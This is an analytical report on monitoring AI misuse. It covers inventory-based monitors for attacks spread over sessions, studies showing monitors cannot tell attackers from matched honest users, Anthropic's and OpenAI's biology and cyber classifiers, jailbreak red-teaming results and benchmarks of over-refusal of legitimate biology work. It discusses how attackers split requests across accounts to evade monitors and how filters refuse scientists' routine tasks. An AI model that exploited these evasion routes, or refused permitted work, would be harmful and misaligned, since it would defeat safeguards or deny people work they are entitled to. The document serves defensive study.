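A monitor that tracks capabilities has to recognise what the model's answers would enable somebody to do and apply a rule for when that becomes too much. It doesn't have to work out what the user wants. Two studies from August 2026 tested this idea under almost opposite conditions. In Isak and Dressman's test, each attacker kept to one account, and the honest users were having ordinary conversations. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the service couldn't connect the attacker's accounts, and many honest users asked for exactly what the attacker needed.

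### How Magnet keeps its inventory

Magnet, Isak and Dressman's monitor, keeps an inventory of the attack components that each user has obtained. After each session, a language model marks every component on the experts' list with a 1 if the session produced it and a 0 if it didn't. Session j therefore becomes a row of ones and zeros, v_j. Magnet combines a user's rows with a logical OR, so a component counts as obtained if any session produced it:

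V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

The alarm sounds when V contains a set share of the components of any listed attack.

Suppose the list has five components, A to E. Attack X needs A, B, C and D, attack Y needs D and E, and the threshold is 75%.

| Session | Components produced | Inventory afterwards | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | none | A | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | A, C | A, C | 50% | 0% |
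| 4 | D | A, C, D | 75% | 50% |

The alarm sounds after session 4, although no single session produces more than two components. Isak and Dressman argue that scoring each session and then discarding its content means judging too early what matters. Component A looks worthless in session 1 and becomes important only in combination with C and D.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, give a theoretical reason for keeping such a record. They prove that a stateless monitor cannot be both completely safe and helpful if the same request helps an honest user in one conversation and completes an attack in another. Storing a fixed number of recent requests doesn't solve this in general, because the request that reveals the attack may be older. Under their assumptions, a monitor can be both safe and helpful if it keeps a running record of whatever it needs to judge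 the next answer.

Magnet's inventory is a simple record of this kind. La Malfa and colleagues also prove that an exact record may have to distinguish exponentially many situations, but this doesn't necessarily require much storage. For example, a list of 20 components allows more than a million different inventories, but each can be stored as 20 yes-or-no entries.

### Three monitors on 336 cases

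Isak and Dressman generated attacks with nine models in two areas of harm, phishing and improvised incendiary weapons. On average, the attacks succeeded 37% of the time when spread over separate sessions and 19% of the time when contained in a single message, though some models showed no such difference.

The researchers then compared three monitors, all running on the same language model. One judged each session alone. Another kept a compressed history, made up of the 20 messages that most resembled descriptions of the listed attacks, and judged those together. The third was Magnet. Recall is the share of attacks that a monitor catches, and F1 combines it with precision:

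F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the paper's percentages if half of the 336 cases were attacks.

| Monitor | Attacks caught, out of 168 | False alarms, out of 168 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 75 | 3 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 121 | 7 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
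| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Memory clearly helped, but Magnet's lead over the compressed history is five attacks, or three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Another of the paper's results suggests that scores can vary by more than that between runs. When attackers tried to crowd the evidence out of the record, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the compressed history and varied between 62% and 73% for Magnet. Attackers can't remove a component from Magnet's inventory by adding material, so that variation probably came from the language model marking the same material differently on different runs.

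The researchers also argue that ordinary traffic obscures the evidence in a compressed history, but in their own test, adding benign sessions barely changed the F1 of any of the three monitors.

F1 depends on how common attacks are, so Pramod and colleagues don't use it. With the same error rates but only one attack per 100 cases, F1 would drop to 28% for Magnet, 28% for single sessions and 25% for the compressed history. Magnet would lose its advantage over the simplest monitor because its extra false alarms would offset the extra attacks it catches. These estimates are based on only a few false alarms, so the exact order means little. But six false alarms in 168 benign cases is a rate of 3.6%, which would flag about 360,000 honest people on a service with 10 million users.

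#### Who counted as honest

The benign cases were failed attack attempts and ordinary ChatGPT conversations from a public log. Neither group was chosen to include people who need several listed components for their jobs, such as the web developer who collects a login form and some email code. The false alarm rate among these people could be far higher than 3.6%.

Failed attacks are also an odd choice of benign case. An attack counted as successful if it obtained at least half the items on a checklist, so an attacker who obtained 40% counted as benign. Magnet uses a very similar rule, since it measures the share of components obtained. The labels therefore match Magnet's method more closely than its two rivals' methods, which may have favored Magnet in the comparison.

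The compressed history comes from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), whose benchmark treats honest users more carefully by reporting false alarms on clean benign traffic separately from those on benign traffic that resembles an attack. Azarafrooz's version keeps 50 pieces of the history and Isak and Dressman's keeps 20, so Magnet may not have been compared with the strongest version of the method. In Azarafrooz's tests, reading the entire log of requests at once lost about half its recall on attacks that were visible only across sessions, and so did judging each session alone. Only the 50-piece memory maintained its recall. The benchmark has just 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, and the tests used one family of models, but the results suggest that a monitor able to read the whole log still needs to choose what to keep.

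Magnet's 75% recall was also measured under easy conditions. The attackers didn't change accounts or adapt to the monitor, and experts had listed the components of their attacks in advance.

### Would the hard component be enough?

Magnet gives every component the same weight. Suppose B is the bottleneck in the earlier example, and anyone can get A, C and D from a textbook. The user in the table sets off the alarm without obtaining B. An attacker who already has the easy components and seeks only B reaches 25% and never sets it off. A monitor that tracked only B would flag the attacker but not the user in the table.

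The published results cannot show which rule is better, because Isak and Dressman did not identify a bottleneck among their components and left weighting for future work. To settle the question, researchers would first have to measure which component is the bottleneck. They could give novices help with every component of a harmless stand-in task except one, leaving out a different component for each group. The bottleneck is the component for which withholding help most reduces the number of completed tasks.

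The marking model would then read all the sessions once, and the researchers would apply three rules to the same marks. The first rule counts all components equally, as Magnet does. The second counts only the bottleneck, and the third weights each component by how much the novices' completion dropped without it. Because the marks are identical, any difference between the results must come from the rules.

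The honest users in this experiment should include people who need each component for their work, especially the bottleneck. Some attackers should use one account, some should use several, and some should already have the easy components when they start. The researchers would set all three rules to the same false positive rate and measure how many attackers each rule flags before the attackers complete the harm. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 75% catch rate from a 70% one, they would need to test each rule on about 1,250 attacks, or fewer if they used the same attacks for every rule.

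If the bottleneck rule did as well as counting, a company could stop keeping an inventory on every user, and its monitor would keep working when attackers changed accounts. Counting might still do better if many honest people need the bottleneck component but few of them collect the others. Recording the easy components would then show which of the people asking for the bottleneck component might be attackers.

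### Recognising the request but not the attacker

Sun and colleagues tested eight monitors that a company could build. They held back 21 of their 91 tasks for the final test. These tasks had 81 attack requests and 2,491 matched benign requests, and the researchers added 720,000 ordinary requests. They set each monitor's threshold on other tasks, aiming to refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones.

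One of the eight was TwinGate, which groups requests by their apparent purpose without information about who sent them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had introduced it a few months earlier.

The first column of figures below gives the AUC for distinguishing requests for a listed operation from ordinary requests, and the second gives the AUC for distinguishing attack requests from matched benign ones. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both.

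| Monitor | Listed operation or ordinary request? | Attack or matched request? | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 0.986 | 0.489 | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Granite Guardian, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.723 | 0.499 | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 0.782 | 0.496 | 100% | 0% |
| Groups of similar requests across accounts | 0.969 | 0.502 | 100% | 0% |
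| Running summary of related requests | 0.982 | 0.533 | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Comparison with descriptions of known tasks | 0.970 | 0.519 | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| Ledger of neutrally worded requests | 0.989 | 0.542 | 100% | 0% |
| Comparison with stored examples | not reported | 0.512 | 93.9% | 1.42% |

Five of the eight monitors detected the listed operations well, with AUCs between 0.969 and 0.989, but none could distinguish the attacker from an honest user who wanted the same thing. The three monitors that stopped the most attacks exceeded the 1% limit on matched requests. The best monitor within the limits, the running summary, let 97.64% of attacks succeed.

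The running-summary monitor did about as well as refusing requests at random. It refused 0.65% of attack requests and 0.64% of matched requests. A task in this test takes about four requests, and refusing any one of them stops the attack. Randomly refusing 0.64% of all requests for listed operations would therefore stop about 2.5% of attacks, and the monitor stopped 2.36%.

#### A template that looked like a detector

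Originally, every matched request began with the same 162 characters of template text, which the attack requests lacked. Several monitors learned to detect this template and scored above 0.99, apparently spotting attackers almost perfectly. After the researchers noticed the template and deleted it, every monitor scored between 0.49 and 0.54 (the second column of figures), although most still recognised the operations well. Machine-written benign requests can easily contain clues of this kind, so a high score on a test that uses them should prompt a search for such clues.

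The researchers also designed the test so that wording could not reveal the attacker. In the replays that measured attack success, they rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's. The scores near 0.5 show that a monitor can identify exactly what a request is for without gaining any information about who sent it. They do not predict how often a monitor would recognise a real attacker, who may be less careful.

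#### How much better monitors could help

These monitors were weaker than they could have been. The four that use a language model as a judge used one with only two billion parameters, and it processed at most 400 characters of each request. For nearly all the matched requests, those characters contained only background text. A larger model had difficulty recognising when several requests together completed a task, with an AUC of 0.758. Catching every complete set meant wrongly flagging 48% of the incomplete ones.

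Better recognition would not change the overall result much. By Theorem 1, even an ideal monitor stops only about 6% of attacks if it may refuse at most 1% of matched requests and the accounts reveal nothing.

Thresholds also transferred badly to unfamiliar tasks. On 11 families of tasks that the monitors had never seen, the running summary let only 2.5% of attacks succeed, but it refused 65% of matched requests, up from 0.64%. Even when Sun and colleagues chose thresholds for these families, 96% of attacks succeeded at a limit of 1% and 60% at a limit of 10%.

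TwinGate's performance depended heavily on the honest traffic used to test it. In its original test, it caught more than 76% of malicious goals with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The benign traffic in that test included harmless goals split into pieces, but no honest requests chosen to match what the attackers needed. In the later study, which had the same lead author, TwinGate blocked nothing within the limits, partly because the adapted version read only about 4% of each request. The researchers fixed this but still found no usable threshold, because nearly every request, from attackers and honest users, closely resembled an earlier one.

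### Perfect recognition with three kinds of memory

Sun and colleagues ran a perfect tally, a privileged monitor that knows the exact function of every request. Because this monitor has no trouble recognizing what each request is for, its results depend entirely on which requests it adds together.

| Requests that the monitor adds together | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|
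| All requests, from everyone | 0% | 22.34% |
| Each account's requests, when the attacker uses new accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Requests whose answers reach the same person | 0% | 0% |

The second row, from the unfamiliar families, shows how Magnet would perform if it recognised every component perfectly but the attacker obtained each one through a different account. No account's inventory would fill up. Magnet could still raise an alarm if a single component were enough to trigger one, but then it would either be a bottleneck monitor or flag nearly every web developer, depending on the component.

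No company can build the monitor in the last row, because the answers are combined outside the service. The gap between the first and last rows therefore shows how much worse a monitor does when it doesn't know who combines them.

### When many honest people need the guarded step

A bottleneck monitor that refuses everyone who asks for the guarded step only has to recognise that step. This is the first of the two skills that Sun and colleagues measured, and most of the tested monitors did it well. Being unable to identify the attacker doesn't make such a monitor less effective. But better recognition cannot reduce refusals among honest people who really are asking for the step, since the monitor refuses all of them by design.

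A 1% limit on refusals is the same for popular and unpopular steps. If attack requests look the same as honest ones, a monitor that refuses 1% of the legitimate requests for a step also refuses only about 1% of the attack requests, so it offers little protection. To stop attacks at a popular step, the company has to refuse far more honest users or find evidence outside the requests, such as the verified credentials that Wybitul proposes.

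If a step draws only five legitimate requests a month, the company can reasonably refuse every request there. This breaks the 1% limit, because the guard refuses 100% of matched requests, but it turns away only five legitimate requests a month. Sun and colleagues' limits therefore suit a company that wants to keep serving the experts, and are a poor guide for a step that honest users rarely ask about.

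The tests give some evidence that demand matters in practice. On the unfamiliar families, with one matched request for every attack request, the best monitor within the limits let about 40% of first attempts succeed. With about 12 matched requests per attack request, at least 99% succeeded. Retries helped attackers in both cases, and with the heavier demand no monitor within the limits stopped anyone who could try twice.

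A company that accepts more refusals can stop more attacks with ordinary tools. A monitor that compares requests with stored examples stopped every first attempt when set strictly enough, but it also refused 0.093% of all legitimate requests. Requests for listed operations made up only 0.061% of legitimate traffic, so at least a third of the refused requests were for something else. The perfect tally would have refused about 0.016%, so better recognition could cut these refusals to about a sixth, partly by letting through requests that don't involve a listed operation.

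## Biology classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic and OpenAI have screened biology requests on their public services since 2025. Their filters mostly judge the content of an exchange and ignore who is asking, which makes them the closest working examples of monitoring for bottleneck knowledge. The filters refuse a very small share of all traffic, but biologists who use the models for work can be refused more often.

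### From a written list to a classifier

Anthropic launched its filter in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed the filter but could not rule it out. The company worried that a model might significantly help people with a basic science education obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Specialists told the company that this work takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has "one or more bottleneck steps".

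Anthropic builds its filter, called Constitutional Classifiers, from a written list that it calls a constitution. The list divides uses of the model into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that could be legitimate but also matter to the weapons pathways Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic uses the list to generate artificial questions and answers of each kind, then trains language models on them to block harmful exchanges and let permitted ones through.

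The list is narrow on purpose. At launch it covered only biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering some of the other kinds. The filter often blocks single facts that are commonly available, but it isn't meant to, which fits the scarcity test for bottleneck knowledge. Anthropic keeps the details of its pathways private to avoid giving anyone ideas, so outsiders can't check whether the list includes the right steps.

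Before the launch, Anthropic measured how many hazardous questions the filter would block. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the filter blocked every question from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, 72.3% of the questions in a virology test and 64.6% of those in WMDP. Anthropic did not expect the filter to block every question in the last two, because both exclude the most hazardous questions.

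The filter blocked nearly three-quarters of the virology test, even though the test leaves out some clearly hazardous material. This looks good to a defender, but a scientist asking similar questions for ordinary work might be blocked most of the time.

### Reading the answer with the question

The first version of the filter had one classifier for the user's message and another that read only the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that this design could miss harmful information split into harmless-looking pieces. They replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the conversation so far along with the answer as the model writes it.

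A list of temperatures and times might come from a bread recipe or from something dangerous, and often only the question shows which. Reading the question and answer together should therefore help a classifier avoid false positives and catch disguised answers.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. In the final version, the cheap check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes. Those numbers exist anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It averages its scores over neighbouring pieces of text so that a single alarming word does not stop an answer. If the average passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

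final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language model score

The researchers tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal.

They also paid people to attack each version. In the table below, a serious weakness is a method that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

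| Version | Serious weaknesses | Attempts by testers | Computation (first version = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

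The saving in computation is large, though the figures compare the filters with each other and not with the computation needed to run Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, reported 23% extra computation and refusals on 0.38% of traffic. The final version's refusal rate of 0.05% is less than a seventh of that, but the first version in the table already refused only 0.073%, and the two middle versions refused less than the final one.

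The gain in security is less certain than the table suggests. If the final version were as weak as the first, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the test questions and the rewards between rounds. More reassuringly, testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, whereas they had found four for the first. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two language models, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

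Anthropic can also retrain a filter quickly after someone finds a weakness. In one experiment, it generated variations on known attacks and trained a classifier on them, which took 30 to 40 minutes. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

### One answer or all eight

These tests fit the campaign that Anthropic fears most, in which a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and so needs a jailbreak that keeps working. In an earlier public challenge about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the filter on the first question, but only four of them got answers to all eight, each after at least 33 hours of work.

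If an attacker needs help with only a single bottleneck step, though, the worrying number is 339. Anthropic says its measures do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on some questions. It also concedes that they protect less against threats that need little guidance, though it considers such threats less likely. If most of the uplift comes from one or two answers, the published tests measure the wrong thing. A better test would report how often people get the answer for each guarded step and how long it takes them.

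Anthropic gives even less evidence about decomposition. In its safeguards report, it considers an attacker who asks "seemingly benign" questions that eventually inform work on a weapon, and calls this unlikely to succeed because the classifiers are designed to block it. The report includes no test of whether they do. Reading questions and answers together helps when the pieces appear in one conversation, but not when they come from different accounts.

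### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI introduced a similar filter in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI worked with outside experts to describe how different attackers might try to obtain and use a known virus, then looked for *critical steps*. A critical step is one that the attack requires, that several kinds of attacker have in common, and where AI gives central help.

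This standard is close to the definition of a bottleneck step, but it is based only on how much AI would help, not on whether the attacker could get that help elsewhere. A company that follows it strictly could guard knowledge that is also available from a free model.

From this work OpenAI wrote a taxonomy of biological content with three main categories:

- *Biological weaponization* covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
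- *High-risk dual-use biology* covers practical help with designing, changing, growing or deploying a biological agent that can reproduce. Vaccine researchers may need such help too.
- *Low-risk dual-use biology* covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse the first kind and never to give detailed, practical help with dual-use topics. It also added a two-stage monitor around the model. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the response under the taxonomy and determines whether the user may see it. The monitor covers user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and final answers.

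The first stage can tolerate many false alarms. If it mistakes a question about sourdough for microbiology, the second stage clears it, and the user notices at most a delay. A miss matters more because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. OpenAI can therefore set the topic classifier to flag too much rather than too little and leave the hard decisions to the slower model.

A bottleneck monitor has to recognise the critical steps, but the topic classifier recognises only the subject. The taxonomy makes OpenAI's system more specific, but the dual-use category still includes most practical work with viruses and bacteria, so it probably covers far more than those steps.

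#### Judging the step and judging the person

OpenAI also uses automated systems and human experts to review accounts' conversations and find people trying to create a biological threat. It bans them and tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. This review infers intent, and it depends on linking activity to the same person in a way that the two-stage monitor does not.

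Newer models combine the two methods. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use topics for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

| Part of the system | What it judges | What it needs to know about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | The exchange | Nothing outside the conversation |
| OpenAI's two-stage monitor | A message, tool call or answer | Nothing about identity |
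| OpenAI's account review | The person | Conversations and links between accounts |
| Astra's broader refusals | The content, by a standard that depends on the person | Whether OpenAI has flagged the user |
| Exemptions at both companies | The person or organisation | Legitimacy and security practices |

Broader refusals for flagged users could prevent some decomposition, because those users would also lose access to the harmless-looking pieces. But they also make a mistaken flag more harmful. A virologist whose work looks alarming could lose help with routine questions that the model would answer for anyone else.

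OpenAI seems to have kept the two-stage design. NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, says GPT-5.6 uses this design alongside new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it generates text, much as Anthropic's probe does.

### A small rate over all traffic

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, but because the filter targets biology, nearly all of its refusals should go to people who ask about biology.

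If *all* of them do, then the rate among biologists is

refusal rate among biologists = refusal rate overall / biologists' share of requests

| Biologists' share of all requests | Their refusal rate if the overall rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% |

The overall figure isn't enough to tell which row is true. It also counts every refusal, including correct ones, but those are probably a small part of it, for the same reason that false alarms far outnumber real ones in the base-rate example.

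Cunningham and colleagues' method for setting thresholds has the same problem. For most versions, they chose the score at which the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public chatbot log. This keeps refusals rare for the average user, but it doesn't limit how often the classifier refuses a small group of users who ask unusual questions.

Some of the developers' own tests do cover that group, and the rates are much higher. When Anthropic retrained a classifier against new attacks, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. This classifier was an experiment, not the filter users meet, and Anthropic expects that more harmless biology in the training data would help. Still, refusing about one in five harmless questions is far above one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests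 more often than the separate classifiers did. The probe contributes more than half of the final score in their production system, so that system may share some of this tendency.

OpenAI's test of Astra on 156 questions about fixing failed experiments provides a similar hint. Scientists with PhDs based the questions on procedures from their own laboratories. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. It refused about 24% of the questions if the adjustment excludes refusals, or about 15% if it counts them as correct. Even the unadjusted score is above the 36% that OpenAI uses as a mark of strong expert performance, so these refusals probably withhold help that working scientists would value.

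### Independent tests with biologists' work

The most detailed outside test of this burden is *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen specialists wrote 107 research tasks for AI agents, most with data files attached. Of these, 61 are routine tasks adapted from published studies, such as designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. The other 46 are red-team tasks, invented requests that look like normal research but hide a hazard in the data.

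The researchers ran every task three times on 16 combinations of model and agent software, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most on both sets of tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks, which contained hidden hazards.

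Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to the wording of a request and not to the biology behind it. The routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen", which the people who wrote the red-team tasks had avoided.

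These numbers don't mean that Claude refuses 74% of ordinary biology, because the routine tasks often contain risky-sounding language. The authors say that an ideal agent might reasonably refuse some of them. Many probably fall within OpenAI's high-risk dual-use category, in which case the filter did what its designers wanted. Even an intended refusal is a false positive for a scientist whose request was legitimate. Half of the 16 authors work at LatchBio or American Wetware, two biology companies that probably have a commercial interest in fewer refusals.

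The red-team result shows that an attacker's request for a specialised service may contain no suspicious words, but it is limited evidence against the filters. A text filter can't be expected to work out what a protein in an attached file does. The hidden hazards also may not be among the bottleneck steps on Anthropic's or OpenAI's lists, so missing them does not show that the filters miss what they were built to catch.

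Refusals are a greater burden for agents, because one refusal can end a long task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of triggering a refusal that ends the task, about 40% of tasks will fail. A refusal rate that looks acceptable per message can therefore make the tool nearly useless for a whole project.

#### Reacting to the name of a disease

Outsiders can usually see only that a company has blocked a request, not which part of the system blocked it. OpenAI gave AISI more access for its tests of the biology safeguards, including to the monitor's written reasoning, but most researchers have no such access. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* therefore tested six filters that anyone can download, using 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones.

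The Llama Guard 4 filter caught the most threats, at 76%, but refused 55% of the legitimate work. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate work but caught only 9% of the threats. Shieldstral's average danger score was about 14 times as high for the routine tasks as for the threats, so no threshold could have made it useful.

The filters most often refused routine tasks that named a well-known disease or hazard, such as malaria, meningitis or *Salmonella*. Llama Guard flagged legitimate research under its weapons category 34 times, and real threats three times. These filters are general-purpose tools, mostly not built for biology, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters. But it shows how a filter can appear to recognise dangerous steps when it is mostly recognising topics.

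#### More refusals do not mean better judgement

Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave identical biology prompts to 19 leading models, which refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. The company that provided the model predicted refusals, while the region it came from did not. The researchers also measured how well each model separates risky prompts from harmless ones, using Youden's J:

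J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model's J score is zero if it refuses either every prompt or none. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although six other models refused more prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without detecting dual-use requests any better. A stricter filter can evidently refuse many more prompts without adding protection.

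Other results are more favourable to refusals, showing that a model can refuse many high-risk requests and still answer nearly all plainly harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 13 models on 144 harmless biology questions, some about sensitive topics. Beam responded appropriately to 97.2% of them, and the other models to between 97.7% and 100%. Beam also refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk requests, the second-highest rate of the 13.

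The disagreement with Wintermute and colleagues is partly about what counts as a mistake. Of the 398 requests that a model should refuse under the Beam test, 149 concern research that is legitimate but open to exploitation. BioSecBench-Refusal would count refusing much the same kind of work as a mistake. Together the tests suggest that filters and models handle the easy cases well. The burden seems to fall on scientists whose work resembles an attacker's, and better classifiers won't remove their part of it.

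### Exemptions for vetted researchers

Both companies offer these scientists a way round the filter. Anthropic exempts organisations it already has a relationship with, after checking manually that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. An exemption switches off only certain actions of the classifiers. Anthropic keeps monitoring how the organisation uses the model and can turn the filter back on.

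OpenAI announced a trusted access programme for customers in areas such as biodefence and the life sciences. It assesses applicants on their biosafety and security controls and on what they want to do. Approved users get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system still refuses anything in the weaponization category.

OpenAI's division between the two categories follows the number of honest users. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask for help with weaponization, whereas many scientists need dual-use help and have to show who they are to get it. (Companies have begun to vet security professionals for similar reasons.)

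Vetting can remove most of the false positives without letting more attackers through. In an invented example, 2,000 honest experts and ten attackers ask a service about a guarded step. If the company vets 1,800 of the experts and refuses everyone else, it turns away 200 honest people instead of 2,000 and still refuses all ten attackers.

Exempting approved users works only as long as attackers can't get an exemption. They might pass the checks themselves or steal an access key from somebody who has. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and for markets where people sell them, and it requires exempt users to meet security standards. Each additional exempt organisation is another place a key could leak from, so a company that approves applications freely reduces its false positives but loses some coverage.

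Strict checks have a different drawback. A large drug company can easily prove that it is legitimate and has a security team. A doctoral student, a small start-up or a university laboratory in a country where the AI company has few customers may need the same answers but find it much harder to qualify, which would leave them among the 200.

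## Cyber restrictions and incidents in deployed systems

A biology filter can refuse everyone who asks for help with weaponization, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask. In cybersecurity, harmful requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones, because companies pay professionals to break into their networks, and those testers take many of the same steps as criminals. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering their strongest models with different safeguards for the public and for customers they had vetted.

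### Defenders need the attackers' skills

To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it and often show that an attacker could use it. Without that proof, a busy maintainer may not know which flaws to fix first.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how researchers at CERT Polska, Poland's national team for cyber incidents, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. They tested the flaws on real systems and reported them to MikroTik, which released fixes. CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. An attacker could have sent the models much the same requests as the team did before it contacted MikroTik.

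An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in a system to do something the system's owner did not intend, such as giving a stranger access. Writing an exploit can be necessary for an attack, hard for most attackers and easy for a monitor to recognise. But it fails the last of the four tests for bottleneck knowledge because many legitimate users ask for exploits. Monitoring a different stage of the attack may not help, since the most resource-intensive stage in DeepMind's bottleneck analysis includes much of ordinary programming.

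### Four classes of cyber use

Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking in to test a system's security), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
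| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Defenders also use some of the prohibited skills. Professional testers regularly practise avoiding detection, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because it considers the potential harm too great. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the exchange can't verify either, so the public model refuses these requests from everyone.

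The policy on finding flaws includes a version of the scarcity test. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If many models can already find a flaw, refusing gives little protection and makes the flaw harder for defenders to fix.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it then, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the failure as serious. A model that found it today would give an attacker nothing new, because every scanner detects it. The rule makes sense but must be difficult to apply, because the classifier has to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and that difficulty changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

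*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that only just gets past the classifier may unlock only harmless requests.

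### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced Fable for the public and Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, kept this arrangement. According to AWS (2026), Mythos 5.1 retains the model's full cyber and biology capabilities for research in those fields. tbreak reports that Anthropic limited access to it at launch to a set of US organisations.

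When a cyber request to Fable is blocked, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This makes false positives less harmful, because an honest user still gets help, though from a weaker model. It also fits a policy based on uplift, because if attackers can already use Opus 4.8, Anthropic only needs to withhold whatever the stronger model would add.

Access has widened since October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, invites organisations to apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that large business customers can also use Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws,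 without joining the cyber programme. Because Claude Security limits what customers can do with the model, Anthropic may need to know less about them.

### OpenAI's tiers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. In a supervised laboratory test, OpenAI found that Astra could discover previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack in 29 hours. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Few attackers could do this alone, so the skill easily passes the scarcity test.

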